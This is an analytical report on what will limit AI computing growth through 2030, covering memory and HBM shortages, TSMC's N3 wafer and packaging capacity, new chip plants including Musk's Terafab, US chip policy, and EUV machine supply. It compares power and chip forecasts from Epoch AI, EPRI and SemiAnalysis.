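Two gigawatts of Rubin servers also need about 340,000 wafers of DRAM, which TSMC doesn't make. DRAM was also in short supply in 2026, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) worsened the shortage because it uses so much silicon. According to Chiam and colleagues, HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. HBM4, which Rubin uses, takes nearly four times as much, so each gigabyte of it displaces almost four gigabytes that could have gone into phones, PCs or ordinary servers.

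AI companies accept this because HBM is much faster. Patel explains that a stack of HBM4 sends 2,048 bits at a time, about ten billion times a second, or roughly 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary memory attached along the same length of the chip's edge would deliver 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, 20 to 40 times less, and the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. A company could run slower models on cheaper memory, but Patel says that Anthropic could already offer a slower service at a much lower price and doesn't because few customers want one.

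The amount of memory in each chip is also growing. Rubin has 50 percent more HBM than the original Blackwell, and its successor, Rubin Ultra, is supposed to have about four times as much as Rubin. Each Vera processor comes with 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary memory, up from 512 for its predecessor. Memory makers would therefore have to raise output quickly even if Nvidia sold the same number of chips each year. Nvidia is also asking for faster HBM, which manufacturers struggle to make without many rejects.

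Memory makers used to favor HBM because it was more profitable. Then ordinary memory became so expensive that its profit margins matched or passed those on HBM contracts. Patel put phone memory at about $12 a gigabyte in March, or $1.50 a gigabit. HBM4 would have to sell for nearly $6 a gigabit to bring in as much revenue per wafer. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a range of $3 to $5.50 for 2027, from the market research firm TrendForce. The real gap is probably wider, because ordinary memory prices have risen a lot since March and HBM costs more to stack and test. AI chip companies will have to pay more to get memory makers to switch more wafers to HBM, which would make ordinary memory even scarcer.

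Memory makers can't quickly expand both because they built few plants after losing money in 2023. Patel expects no meaningful new plants before late 2027 or 2028.

### Memory prices and allocation in late 2026

DRAM prices were still rising at the end of 2026, though more slowly. The second- and third-quarter figures below come from 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), which reports TrendForce's reading of several press accounts. The 2027 figures are TrendForce's own forecasts.

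| Quarter | Rise from the previous quarter |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026 | About 80% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | About 40% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 10–15% in TrendForce's forecast, about 20% in the press accounts |
| First quarter of 2027 | 5–10% |
| Second quarter of 2027 | 3–8% |
| Third and fourth quarters of 2027 | 0–5% each |

By these figures, DRAM cost roughly three times as much at the end of 2026 as in the first quarter, and its price would rise another 8 to 31 percent during 2027. Counterpoint, another research firm, expects smaller increases and stable prices by mid-2027.

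Slower price rises don't necessarily mean supply has improved. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports that some suppliers of server memory couldn't raise prices as fast as the market because their long-term contracts limited prices to a set range. Server memory was still short in the fourth quarter. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two to three quarters. Total production is unlikely to fall that far while prices are this high, so the cuts probably apply to customers without priority.

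Phone makers were building fewer phones because memory cost so much, yet their memory allocations stayed tight because manufacturers kept moving capacity to servers. PC makers may also get less memory in 2027. Prices for flash memory, used for storage, were rising by 15 to 20 percent in the fourth quarter, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

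Lower phone and PC sales would free memory for other uses, but SemiAnalysis gave two different estimates in March of how far sales would fall. Patel expected phone sales to drop from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026, a 27 percent drop, and to 500 or 600 million in 2027. Chiam and colleagues assumed a decline of 10 to 15 percent for consumer devices in general. A 10 percent decline would free only about 3 percent of the world's DRAM, and Samsung had probably already planned for it.

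A 25 percent cut would free about 7 percent, which is equal in bits to nearly 80 percent of the HBM that AI companies needed in 2026. But a wafer holds only a quarter to a third as many bits when it is used for HBM, so the freed wafers would cover 20 to 27 percent of that demand, and only if the manufacturer could convert its lines.

Memory is also taking a growing share of data center budgets. Patel estimated that it would take 30 percent of the big technology companies' capital spending in 2026. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) put DRAM and flash together at 47 percent of the major cloud companies' spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. TrendForce expects total spending to grow 50 percent in 2027, which would leave about 9 percent less for processors, buildings and power than in 2026. The 2027 share may well be too high, since the same companies are trying to buy more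 processors.

### Packaging: short, but perhaps no longer the limit

Packaging was the main bottleneck a few years earlier, but it is simpler than making the chips themselves, so TSMC could expand it faster. Even so, in October 2025 TSMC described its wafer and packaging capacity for AI as very tight, according to VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary*. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues thought that packaging was tight but easing and that wafers had become the main limit.

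Chip designers had also found other packaging suppliers. Nvidia hired Amkor to package some of its H200 chips, and Amazon and Google have started using Intel's EMIB packaging technology for some of theirs. TSMC had little reason to build far more packaging capacity than its N3 wafers could fill.

TSMC said in July that packaging was still in short supply. StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* reports that the company also welcomed competition in packaging because it would help TSMC sell wafers. If wafers were the only limit, packaging from Intel or Amkor couldn't increase those sales, so packaging may still have been holding back some customers. TSMC may also have been thinking of later years, when it will have more wafers to sell.

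Both accounts can be right, because packaging can fall short of demand without being the bottleneck if wafers are scarcer. The bottleneck can also differ from chip to chip. According to 张, Wei said in October that only TSMC was mass-producing packages five times as large as the biggest area a lithography machine can print at once. A designer who needs a package that size can't take the work elsewhere, even if other packaging companies have spare capacity.

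### Had the shortage eased by November?

H100 rents suggest that it hadn't. The highest rent Patel had seen in the spring was $2.40 an hour. By mid-October, an index of transactions stood at $2.74 and the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). These figures aren't fully comparable, since Patel was describing contracts of two to three years and the advertised rate comes from just 36 listings. But both October figures are higher than the spring one, even though more of the newer chips had arrived by then.

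Rents for the H100 and its successor, the H200, were still rising in the last week of November. Among newer chips, the B200's rent rose while that of the B300, a later Blackwell chip, fell, though a single week's fall means little. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour and the B300 at $10.85. The evidence that high rents reflect a shortage of chips, rather than of powered buildings, comes from memory prices and wafer rationing.

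TSMC's statements changed little over the year. In June, Wei said TSMC was "trying not to become the bottleneck" and supply was "a little bit tight", but he also called the year's growth "insane" and said there were restrictions everywhere in the supply chain. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC was also short of chipmaking equipment because equipment makers couldn't get enough components. In July, Wei said the gap in advanced capacity was far larger than outsiders imagined, according to *魏哲家解析 AI 市況，先進製程產能缺口龐大，未來數年迎接極佳營運前景* (TechNews, 2026).

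The gap between supply and demand was still large in October. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that customers kept raising their forecasts while TSMC expanded, and that Wei couldn't say whether the gap would widen or narrow. He had been more hopeful in June, predicting that supply and demand would eventually balance because companies didn't want a third painful year.

TSMC says it inspected American data centers and found the cloud companies well prepared. This is better evidence that chips are the limit than the shortage alone, because it suggests that these companies could switch on more chips if TSMC made them. But it applies only to TSMC's big cloud customers, and a smaller company could still be waiting for a grid connection.

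### Are the orders real?

A shortage gives buyers a reason to order more than they need. A company that needs 100,000 wafers and expects to receive half of what it requests may ask for 200,000. Once supply improves, it cancels the excess, and a large part of the demand disappears. Rival chip designers may also order wafers for the same data center, since many data centers could hold either Nvidia's GPUs or another company's chips, according to Patel.

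Something like this is already happening with memory. 蘇 reports that PC makers kept buying aggressively in the fourth quarter, even though expensive parts were hurting laptop sales, because they expected less supply in 2027. They will probably stockpile some of that memory, and their purchases will drop when they stop worrying about 2027 supply.

Inflated orders are riskier for a buyer of N3 wafers. Nvidia has made commitments that it can't cancel, and TSMC compares its customers' orders with the data centers under construction. These safeguards reduce the risk that a customer will order more chips than it can install, but not the risk that people won't pay enough to use them later. Patel considers the possibility that AI data centers will earn only middling returns and that Google is wrong to spend so much on them. In October, investors were selling Asian chip shares for similar reasons,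 including doubts that AI companies could keep raising money, according to 박.

If demand did fall, H100 rents would probably fall first, because many of those chips are rented on short contracts that owners can reprice within months. Memory buyers would then try to delay deliveries or renegotiate their long-term contracts, and phone makers would find it easier to get N3 wafers. Unsold stock might build up at TSMC, but its inventory had barely changed by the third quarter, when it was worth 82 days of sales, compared with 80 in the first, though that figure leaves out chips in its customers' warehouses. The clearest sign of a glut would be new chips sitting unused for months in finished buildings with power, because delays in construction or power supply could not explain them.

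## New chip plants from TSMC and Terafab

TSMC is building more plants to relieve the shortage, and Elon Musk wants to build his own because he thinks the industry is growing too slowly. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in April 2026 that a new plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output.

### How a company adds a chip plant

The company first needs permits and a site with enough water and electricity. Preparing a new site takes about two years, judging by the gap between Epoch AI's and Patel's estimates. Building next to an existing plant saves much of that time.

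Builders then put up the shell and the cleanroom, a hall where the air is filtered because a speck of dust can ruin a circuit. Next, crews install the tools, connect them to gases, chemicals and purified water, and adjust each one until it matches the results of its counterparts in older plants. TSMC's second Arizona plant will start volume production at least 14 months after the building's completion.

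Before a new plant can sell chips, engineers have to qualify it by making test wafers and proving that the chips work and last. A wafer typically takes three months or more to go through over a thousand steps, so engineers who change an early step can wait months to test the finished chip.

They also have to raise the yield, the share of chips that work. A common approximation is:

yield = e^(−chip area × defects per unit of area)

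The table applies this to a small phone chip and a large AI processor, which is nearly as large as a lithography machine can print at once.

| Defects per square centimeter | Yield of a 1 cm² phone chip | Yield of an 8 cm² AI processor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |

Halving the defect density from 0.2 to 0.1 per square centimeter yields a tenth more working phone chips, but more than twice as many working AI processors. Designers can rescue some faulty processors by switching off the broken parts, so the real difference is smaller. Even so, a new plant can be useful for making phone chips well before it is much use for making AI processors.

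Sales from a new chip process build up slowly. TSMC's newest process, N2, entered volume production at the end of 2025, but its revenue was too small to register in the first quarter of 2026. It made up 3 percent of wafer revenue in the second quarter and 8 percent in the third.

### Why money saves little time

A lack of money isn't limiting TSMC's investment. 张 reports that the company held about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September 2026, roughly twice its investment budget of $60 billion to $64 billion for the year. It had spent $40.6 billion of that budget by then. To reach even the low end, it would have to spend $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, about 25% more than in any earlier quarter of the year.

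Chipmaking tools are harder to get. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's finance chief foresaw no bottlenecks to the company's expansion, but in October he described equipment supply as tight. Wei also gave higher tool prices as one reason for raising the budget above the $52 billion to $56 billion planned in January, so some of the increase buys the same tools at a higher price.

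Money helps most where TSMC already has a building. Converting 5-nanometer lines to N3 avoids the wait for a new cleanroom, but it leaves less capacity for chips that still use the older process, such as Nvidia's Blackwell. That loss seems small so far. The 5-nanometer family's share of wafer revenue fell from 36 percent in the first quarter to 28 percent in the third, but TSMC's total revenue grew so fast that sales of those wafers stayed at roughly $13 billion a quarter. TSMC is also winding down two old plants that use smaller wafers, and plans to use the space to support its advanced processes.

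Some of TSMC's schedules look shorter than its own rule of two to three years. In April it announced an extra N3 plant in Tainan that would start volume production in the first half of 2027, at most 14 months later. TSMC had almost certainly started work on that building before the announcement. The same is probably true of the second extra Tainan plant, which it announced in October.

### TSMC's plans in October 2026

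TSMC's October call gave these dates for new N3 plants:

| Plant | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| First extra plant in Tainan | First half of 2027 |
| Second plant in Arizona | Third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned |
| Second extra plant in Tainan | First half of 2028 |
| Second plant in Japan | 2028 |

张's summary of the call and 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* both put TSMC's whole program at nearly 25 projects. But in the transcript 张 published, Wei says nearly 20 plants, which better fits his breakdown of 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad. The count includes packaging plants, which don't make wafers. TSMC expects to more than double its yearly N2 capacity in 2027.

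TSMC kept its 2026 budget at $60 billion to $64 billion, compared with $101 billion for the previous three years combined. It plans to spend 70 to 80 percent on advanced processes and 10 to 20 percent on packaging, testing and related work. On average, analysts expect it to invest about $75 billion in 2027, while UBS expects $90 billion. 钛媒体's *台积电批准409亿美元资本预算，用于长期产能扩张* reports that TSMC's board approved another $40.9 billion on November 10, mainly for new capacity and buildings.

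Because plants take so long to build, TSMC has to guess what its customers will want near the end of the decade. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but can't rule out a dip before then. He said in July that he believed each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", since rival companies can't all win the same business.

TSMC didn't say how many wafers these plants would add. The best figures come from Taiwanese press reports about its briefings to suppliers, which *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산* (정승필, 2026) summarized in September. The reports put N3 capacity at 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 180,000 at the end of 2026 and 210,000 in mid-2027. The Arizona plant won't have started by then, so the increase has to come mostly from Tainan and from converted lines.

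An analyst on the July call said investors assumed that demand for TSMC's most advanced wafers was 30 to 50 percent above supply. Wei said only that the gap was very big. If N3 capacity was then about 150,000 wafers a month, an increase to 210,000 would add 40 percent, enough to close a gap in the middle of that range if demand did not grow. TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, so it must expect demand to grow at least as fast as its capacity.

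### From wafers to gigawatts

The reported expansion adds 80,000 to 90,000 N3 wafers a month between the end of 2025 and mid-2027. The table converts those wafers into computing capacity using Patel's figures for a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin servers: 55,000 N3 wafers, 170,000 memory wafers and $50 billion. The calculation assumes that every added wafer goes to AI and that the plants run full all year.

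| Each year | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Added N3 wafers | 960,000 | 1,080,000 |
| IT capacity they could supply | 17.5 GW | 19.6 GW |
| Memory wafers needed | 3.0 million | 3.3 million |
| Power at the sites (1.4 times IT capacity) | 24 GW | 27 GW |
| Generating capacity with a 20% reserve | 29 GW | 33 GW |
| Cost of the finished computing | $870 billion | $980 billion |

The added wafers alone could therefore supply about as much computing each year as Patel expected the United States to install in 2026. They would also need 250,000 to 280,000 memory wafers a month, the whole output of two or three large memory plants if each makes around 100,000. Until new memory plants open, memory makers would have to take most of those wafers from phones, PCs and ordinary servers.

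Finding that much power every year is also hard. All the on-site generators that data center companies had ordered by September 2026 could power only a little over two years' worth of the added chips. But the chips will be sold around the world, so the American grid won't have to power all of them.

Counting all of TSMC's N3 wafers gives a larger figure of about 39 GW of IT capacity a year, assuming 210,000 wafers a month and the 86 percent AI share that SemiAnalysis estimates for 2027. Data centers with that capacity would draw 55 GW, roughly as much as all the world's AI chips needed in 2026. This is close to an upper limit, because some of the 86 percent goes into network switches and other supporting chips. The estimate also uses a production rate for mid-2027, and chips from wafers started then won't be running in data centers until about the beginning of 2028.

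Packaging capacity also has to grow. According to the same press reports, TSMC is considering a target of 260,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2028. In July, Wei also mentioned shortages of chip testers and of power management chips, which regulate the electricity inside a server and come from much older plants. A shortage of these cheap parts can delay expensive servers, though manufacturers should be able to increase their supply faster than N3 capacity.

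### Terafab

Musk announced Terafab in Austin, Texas, in March 2026. Carlson and Grush (2026) report in *Musk says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI chip project to kick off in Texas* that Tesla and SpaceX will run it together, starting with a smaller plant that can make and test chips of any kind. Musk explained the project by saying, "We either build the Terafab or we don't have the chips." Two types of chip are planned, one for cars and robots and the other for data centers in space. Musk has said the plant will use a 2-nanometer process.

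He wants enough chips for 100 to 200 GW of computing a year on Earth and a terawatt a year in space, but has given no dates. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, the Earth target would take 460,000 to 920,000 wafers a month, two to four times TSMC's N3 capacity in mid-2027. The space target would take about 22 times that capacity. A 2-nanometer process would need fewer wafers per gigawatt, but still far too many for those targets to be realistic within a few years.

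Terafab also starts without its own manufacturing process, so it needs a partner. *Elon Musk confirms discussions with TSMC about Terafab chipmaking collaboration* (Shilov, 2026) reported on October 3 that Intel was the only other named partner and that the plant would supply only Tesla, SpaceX and xAI. TSMC first publicly confirmed its talks with Musk on October 15, according to *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab* (Chen, 2026). Wei said that various arrangements were possible, but that TSMC would have to run the plant. TSMC was separately considering Texas for its own plants, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk*.

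Musk may accept that condition. Seyfferth (2026), in *Musk könnte TSMC laut Digitimes doch die Terafab betreiben lassen*, passed on a report from the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes in early November that Musk might let TSMC build and operate Terafab. TSMC already has a similar arrangement in Dresden, Germany, where it runs and owns 70 percent of a plant, and three European chip companies own the rest.

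A deal with TSMC would make Terafab much more likely to produce good chips, because TSMC would bring a process that already works. But less of the plant's output would be a net addition to the world's supply, because TSMC would need engineers and tools for it that could otherwise go to Tainan or Arizona. On TSMC's own timetable, a plant that broke ground in early 2027 would start production in 2029 or 2030, too late to ease the shortage of 2026 and 2027, and would reach full output one or two years after that. Musk's companies might then buy fewer chips from Nvidia, leaving more for other buyers.

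### What Samsung and Intel can add

Samsung and Intel are the only other companies outside China that can make chips nearly as advanced as TSMC's best. Both have unused capacity, and TSMC's shortage gives customers a reason to try them. In July 2025, Samsung won a $16.5 billion contract to make Tesla's AI6 chip at its new plant in Taylor, near Austin. Intel offers its 18A process and is developing a successor, 14A.

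A customer moving a TSMC design to another foundry must redo much of the chip to fit that foundry's design rules, make test versions and wait for the foundry to prepare capacity. Wei says this takes about five years, but he has an obvious interest in discouraging customers from leaving. His estimate is probably too long for a foundry that already has a working process and an empty cleanroom. Still, a company that switched in 2026 would be unlikely to get many chips before 2028.

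Both companies can help sooner in other ways. Intel can package more of the chips that TSMC makes, as it already does for Amazon and Google. Intel also buys wafers from TSMC for some of its PC processors. Each processor that it moves to its own plants frees capacity at TSMC without requiring any AI company to redesign its chips.

Samsung may contribute more through memory than through its foundry, because AI servers need so many memory wafers. Its memory profits could pay for foundry expansion, but they are so high in 2026 that Samsung has little reason to put scarce staff and tools into a foundry business that has struggled to win customers.

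### American policy: moving plants or adding them

The US government has used subsidies, tariffs and a shareholding to attract chip plants. The CHIPS Act of 2022 led to grants of up to $6.6 billion for TSMC and about $4.7 billion for Samsung. Congress also created a tax credit for chip plants, and in 2025 raised it from 25 to 35 percent of the investment for projects that start construction by the end of 2026. TSMC has since raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion, 40 times its grant, so the tax credit and the tariffs probably matter far more to it than the grant.

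The new US chip tariffs give companies a reason to build in the United States even when production costs more there. Under a January 2026 trade agreement, a Taiwanese company that is building an American plant can import chips equal to up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying the tariffs. Once the plant is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity, so a company has to keep building new plants to keep the higher limit.

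The government bought about 10 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025, mostly with grant money that Intel had not yet received. Wei said in July that TSMC gets government support too, although it doesn't announce it. He added that money is welcome but that chipmakers win orders through their technology, manufacturing and customers' trust.

These policies affect where plants go, but whether they increase the world's supply of chips depends on what TSMC would have done without them. If tools are scarce, sending a machine to Arizona leaves one fewer for Tainan, and the policy only moves capacity. It may reduce the total a little if the American plant takes longer to reach a good yield. TSMC expects its foreign plants to lower its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points over the next several years. At its 2026 revenue of about $176 billion, that would cost $5 billion to $7 billion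 a year.

An N3 plant in Arizona can add wafers that Taiwan might not have the room or power to make. StatementDog reports that in January, when an analyst asked about electricity, TSMC's managers named Taiwan's power supply as their first concern. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and in April, during the war in the Middle East, its government had secured enough natural gas to last at least through May. TSMC also reserves land in Taiwan for its newest process, to keep those plants close to its researchers. The Arizona plant would keep running if fighting or a blockade cut Taiwan off.

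Aid to Intel is more likely to add capacity than aid to TSMC, because Intel might otherwise have canceled plants for lack of money. TSMC had plenty of cash and customers, and would probably have built most of its new plants somewhere even without aid. It still plans 13 plants in Taiwan and only five or six abroad, so American policy has moved some of its growth but not most of it.

### When the limit could shift

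TSMC's wafer supply will probably remain a bottleneck for the big cloud companies through most of 2027. Memory is likely to become at least as tight that year, because N3 output is due to grow before any large memory plants open. A company that secures more N3 wafers in early 2027 could then have finished processors but too little HBM to go with them.

Power could limit American AI computing again from 2028. By then the new plants in Tainan and Arizona should be producing, memory makers should have started opening theirs, and SemiAnalysis expects the American grid to have used up its spare capacity. If all the N3 growth arrives on time, companies will need tens of gigawatts of new power every year. They can still get piston engines and smaller turbines within one to three years of ordering, so those that order in 2026 or early 2027 should avoid the worst of the power shortage. Companies that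 wait to order until chips are plentiful may have to store chips they can't power, as Microsoft did in 2025.

A delay at the chip plants would put off that change. TSMC can finish its buildings on time and still lack the tools to fill them, particularly EUV machines. Wafers would then stay scarce in 2028, and some of the generators AI companies are buying would have no new chips to power.

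## How much computing could be built in 2030

Estimates for 2030 range from a few gigawatts to 200 gigawatts, mostly because they measure different things. Some cover the power one company would need to train one model. Others cover the power for all the AI chips running then, or for all the new chips the world's chip plants could make in a year.

### Epoch AI's 2024 study

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated the largest training run one company could carry out in 2030. The computation used to train the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, a 2030 run would take about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took.

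Epoch AI estimated the power for such a run by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s drawing up to 27 MW. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computing, but chips would do four times as much per watt, simpler number formats would double that, and the run would last three times as long. Together these three changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW.

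Epoch AI next estimated how much power a company could get. American data centers of all kinds had about 40 GW in 2024, and forecasts by utilities and analysts suggested growth of around 15 percent a year, to 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary computing would need 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI assumed that the largest company would have a third of the AI capacity and could devote 80 percent of its share to one training run spread over many sites. That gives about 8 GW, with a range of 2 to 45 GW.

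The study made separate estimates for chips, training data and latency, which is the time that calculations and signals take to pass through a model. Latency matters because some training steps have to wait for others, however many chips a company owns.

| Input | Largest run it would allow in 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
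| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Power was the tightest limit in these estimates. If 6 GW is enough for 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 8 GW is enough for about 2.7 × 10²⁹, while the middle estimate for chips allowed 9 × 10²⁹. But this result depended on the cautious assumption that nobody would build more power for data centers than utilities and analysts already expected. Epoch AI thought power might be easier to expand than chip production if companies planned three to five years ahead.

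Epoch AI's follow-up study, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, found that the time spent moving data limits training beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, a tenth of the run that the first study estimated to be feasible. Processing much more data in each batch might get around this limit.

### What has happened since

AI companies got power much faster than the 2024 forecasts implied. Patel says over 70 percent of AI data centers are in the United States. That share of the roughly 55 GW that the world's AI chips needed in 2026 is nearly 40 GW, more than the study's forecast for 2030. Even if a quarter of those chips had not yet been installed or powered, American AI data centers would have reached the 2030 figure about four years early.

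The study also underestimated the risk of a wafer shortage. It projected that packaging and high-bandwidth memory would limit chip production, and assumed that data center GPUs would take about 20 percent of the most advanced wafers made through 2030. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI took just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026.

AI companies grew quickly before 2026 partly because they took over capacity that phone and PC makers had used. Patel argues that little of that capacity is left to take. Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, so further growth depends mainly on new plants and machines. He therefore expects chips to limit growth more than power in 2030, the reverse of the 2024 result.

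### Forecasts for one run and for all AI

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the power industry's research institute wrote with Epoch AI, forecast demand without asking whether anyone could supply it. For a single training run, it used this relation:

growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in run length × growth in efficiency)

Each year, the computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold, while runs became 26 percent longer and hardware became 40 percent more efficient. Dividing 4 by 1.26 and 1.4 shows that power grew about 2.3-fold a year. EPRI expected power to grow slightly faster because runs can't keep getting longer. They already last 100 days or more, and a run that started later on better chips would overtake one lasting over 15 months. The largest runs of 2025, for xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, used a data center with a peak power of about 150 MW.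 The forecast for 2030 is 4 to 16 GW.

EPRI also forecast that the power capacity of all AI data centers would grow from about 10 GW worldwide in 2025 to more than 100 GW by 2030, half of that in the United States. Its lowest scenario, in which AI investment grows only 5 percent a year, gave 60 GW worldwide. The world's AI chips probably needed nearly that much by the end of 2026. Epoch AI counted roughly 30 GW at the end of 2025. If that total grew 64 percent a year, one of the rates EPRI used, it would pass 200 GW at the start of 2030.

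| Estimate | What it covers | Figure for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | One training run in the US | About 8 GW (2–45 GW) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | All AI data centers in the US | About 30 GW |
| EPRI, 2025 | One training run | 4–16 GW |
| EPRI, 2025 | All AI data centers worldwide | Over 100 GW |
| Patel, 2026 | New AI chips made in a year, worldwide | Up to 200 GW |

Patel's figure is for IT capacity, while the others include cooling and other losses. It also counts only one year's production, whereas the others count everything that would be running at one time, including chips from earlier years.

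The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), expects neither energy nor chips to stop the largest training runs from growing at current rates before 2030. It says that American power projects can probably support runs of around 10 GW. It considers the limits on chip production significant, but expects that the biggest companies can keep growing by taking a large share of the world's chips, as long as investment continues. Although more than 100 experts contributed, the report doesn't independently confirm other estimates, because it uses the same 4 to 16 GW range as EPRI and the same estimates of chip supply as Epoch AI's 2024 study. It also lists energy, chip manufacturing and capital spending among the constraints with little evidence behind them.

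Their conclusion is compatible with a severe shortage of chips. In early 2025 the largest run used about 150 MW of the 10 GW of AI capacity worldwide, or 1.5 percent. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If the largest run grows fourfold a year and the total keeps growing 2.6-fold, the largest run's share rises by about half each year and reaches 13 percent in early 2030. That is half the 26 percent that the 2024 study estimated one run could use. The leading company could therefore keep up the trend until 2030 while smaller ones struggled to buy chips.

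The share would reach 26 percent within about two more years, and the largest run would then have to grow more slowly. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts an earlier slowdown, with training computation growing three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, about when AI companies run out of natural text to train on.

### Patel's limit from EUV machines

Patel starts from the machines that print the finest chip layers. For each layer, a machine shines a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating across the whole wafer, which counts as one pass. An N3 wafer has about 70 such layers, 20 of which need EUV light.

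A gigawatt of Rubin servers needs 55,000 N3 wafers, which take 20 passes each, or 1.1 million passes altogether. Memory and the older 5-nanometer chips need another 176,000 wafers. Those wafers take only about five passes each, but they add about 900,000 passes, almost half of the total of about 2 million.

A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, so it makes about 590,000 passes a year. Producing one gigawatt per year takes 2 million passes, which requires 3.4 machines. Patel rounds this up to 3.5.

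Chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines in early 2026. Patel expected ASML to make about 70 that year, 80 in 2027, and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade. That would add about 430 machines and bring the total to roughly 700 at the end of 2030. If all of them made AI chips, they could produce 200 GW of chips a year.

The machines cost $300 million to $400 million each, so 3.5 of them cost about $1.2 billion. The gigawatt of computing they make possible every year costs $50 billion, so AI companies could easily afford to pay double for the machines. Patel doubts that this would speed up deliveries much, because the parts are so hard to make.

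ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego, where lasers hit falling droplets of tin until they give off EUV light. Zeiss in Germany makes the optics, including about 18 curved mirrors per machine, each built from many extremely thin layers. Patel guesses that fewer than 1,000 people at Zeiss do this work, and few others have the skills. The stages that hold the wafer and the pattern accelerate at about nine times the force of gravity and must still align to within about a nanometer. ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it, which takes many months.

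Suppliers have also been reluctant to expand. Patel says each company in the chain plans for somewhat less demand than its customer does, so a mirror maker several steps removed from an AI company plans for much less than the AI company forecasts.

### ASML's plans in October 2026

ASML has since planned to grow faster than Patel expected. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, reported that ASML planned to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028. If those percentages apply to the number of EUV machines, output would rise from 70 in 2026 to 91 in 2027 and 118 in 2028, passing Patel's figure for the end of the decade about two years early. However, the percentages may also cover ASML's older types of machine, which would make the comparison less reliable.

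ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that even that planned supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). ASML was looking for ways to add more, especially from 2028, and had started building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September. It has plenty of money for this. Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, reported a quarterly profit of €4.96 billion, up from €2.92 billion in the previous quarter.

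Some of ASML's customers wanted to discuss orders for 2029 and 2030. Dwarkesh Patel suggested in the spring that early orders might persuade ASML to expand, and that now seems to be happening. But machines that ASML adds in 2029 or 2030 will add little to the computing available in 2030, because each takes months to install and turning its first wafers into working servers takes months more.

EUV machines were not yet the main limit in 2026. If all of TSMC's AI wafers in mid-2027 went into Rubin servers, they would give about 39 GW a year. That would take around 140 EUV machines, a third of the number chipmakers should have by then. Patel thinks the shortage of cleanrooms to house the machines matters more through 2027, and that the machines themselves will become the main limit in 2028 or 2029.

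### Changing the assumptions

Patel's 200 GW is sensitive to several assumptions. Each row below changes only one of them.

| Change | New AI chips a year |
|---|---|
| None | 200 GW |
| AI gets half of the machines' time | 100 GW |
| Machines average 100 wafers an hour instead of 75 | 267 GW |
| Each gigawatt needs twice as much memory | 139 GW |
| ASML makes 91 machines in 2027 and 118 a year from 2028 | 219–233 GW |
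| Only machines delivered by the end of 2028 count, on Patel's schedule | 140–154 GW |

AI's share of ASML's machines matters most, because the same machines also make chips for phones, PCs and ordinary servers. The machines will probably get faster too. Patel ignored this to keep the calculation simple, but ASML is working to double the power of the light source from 500 to 1,000 watts. Nvidia plans to put far more memory in each chip, which would work against the gain from faster machines.

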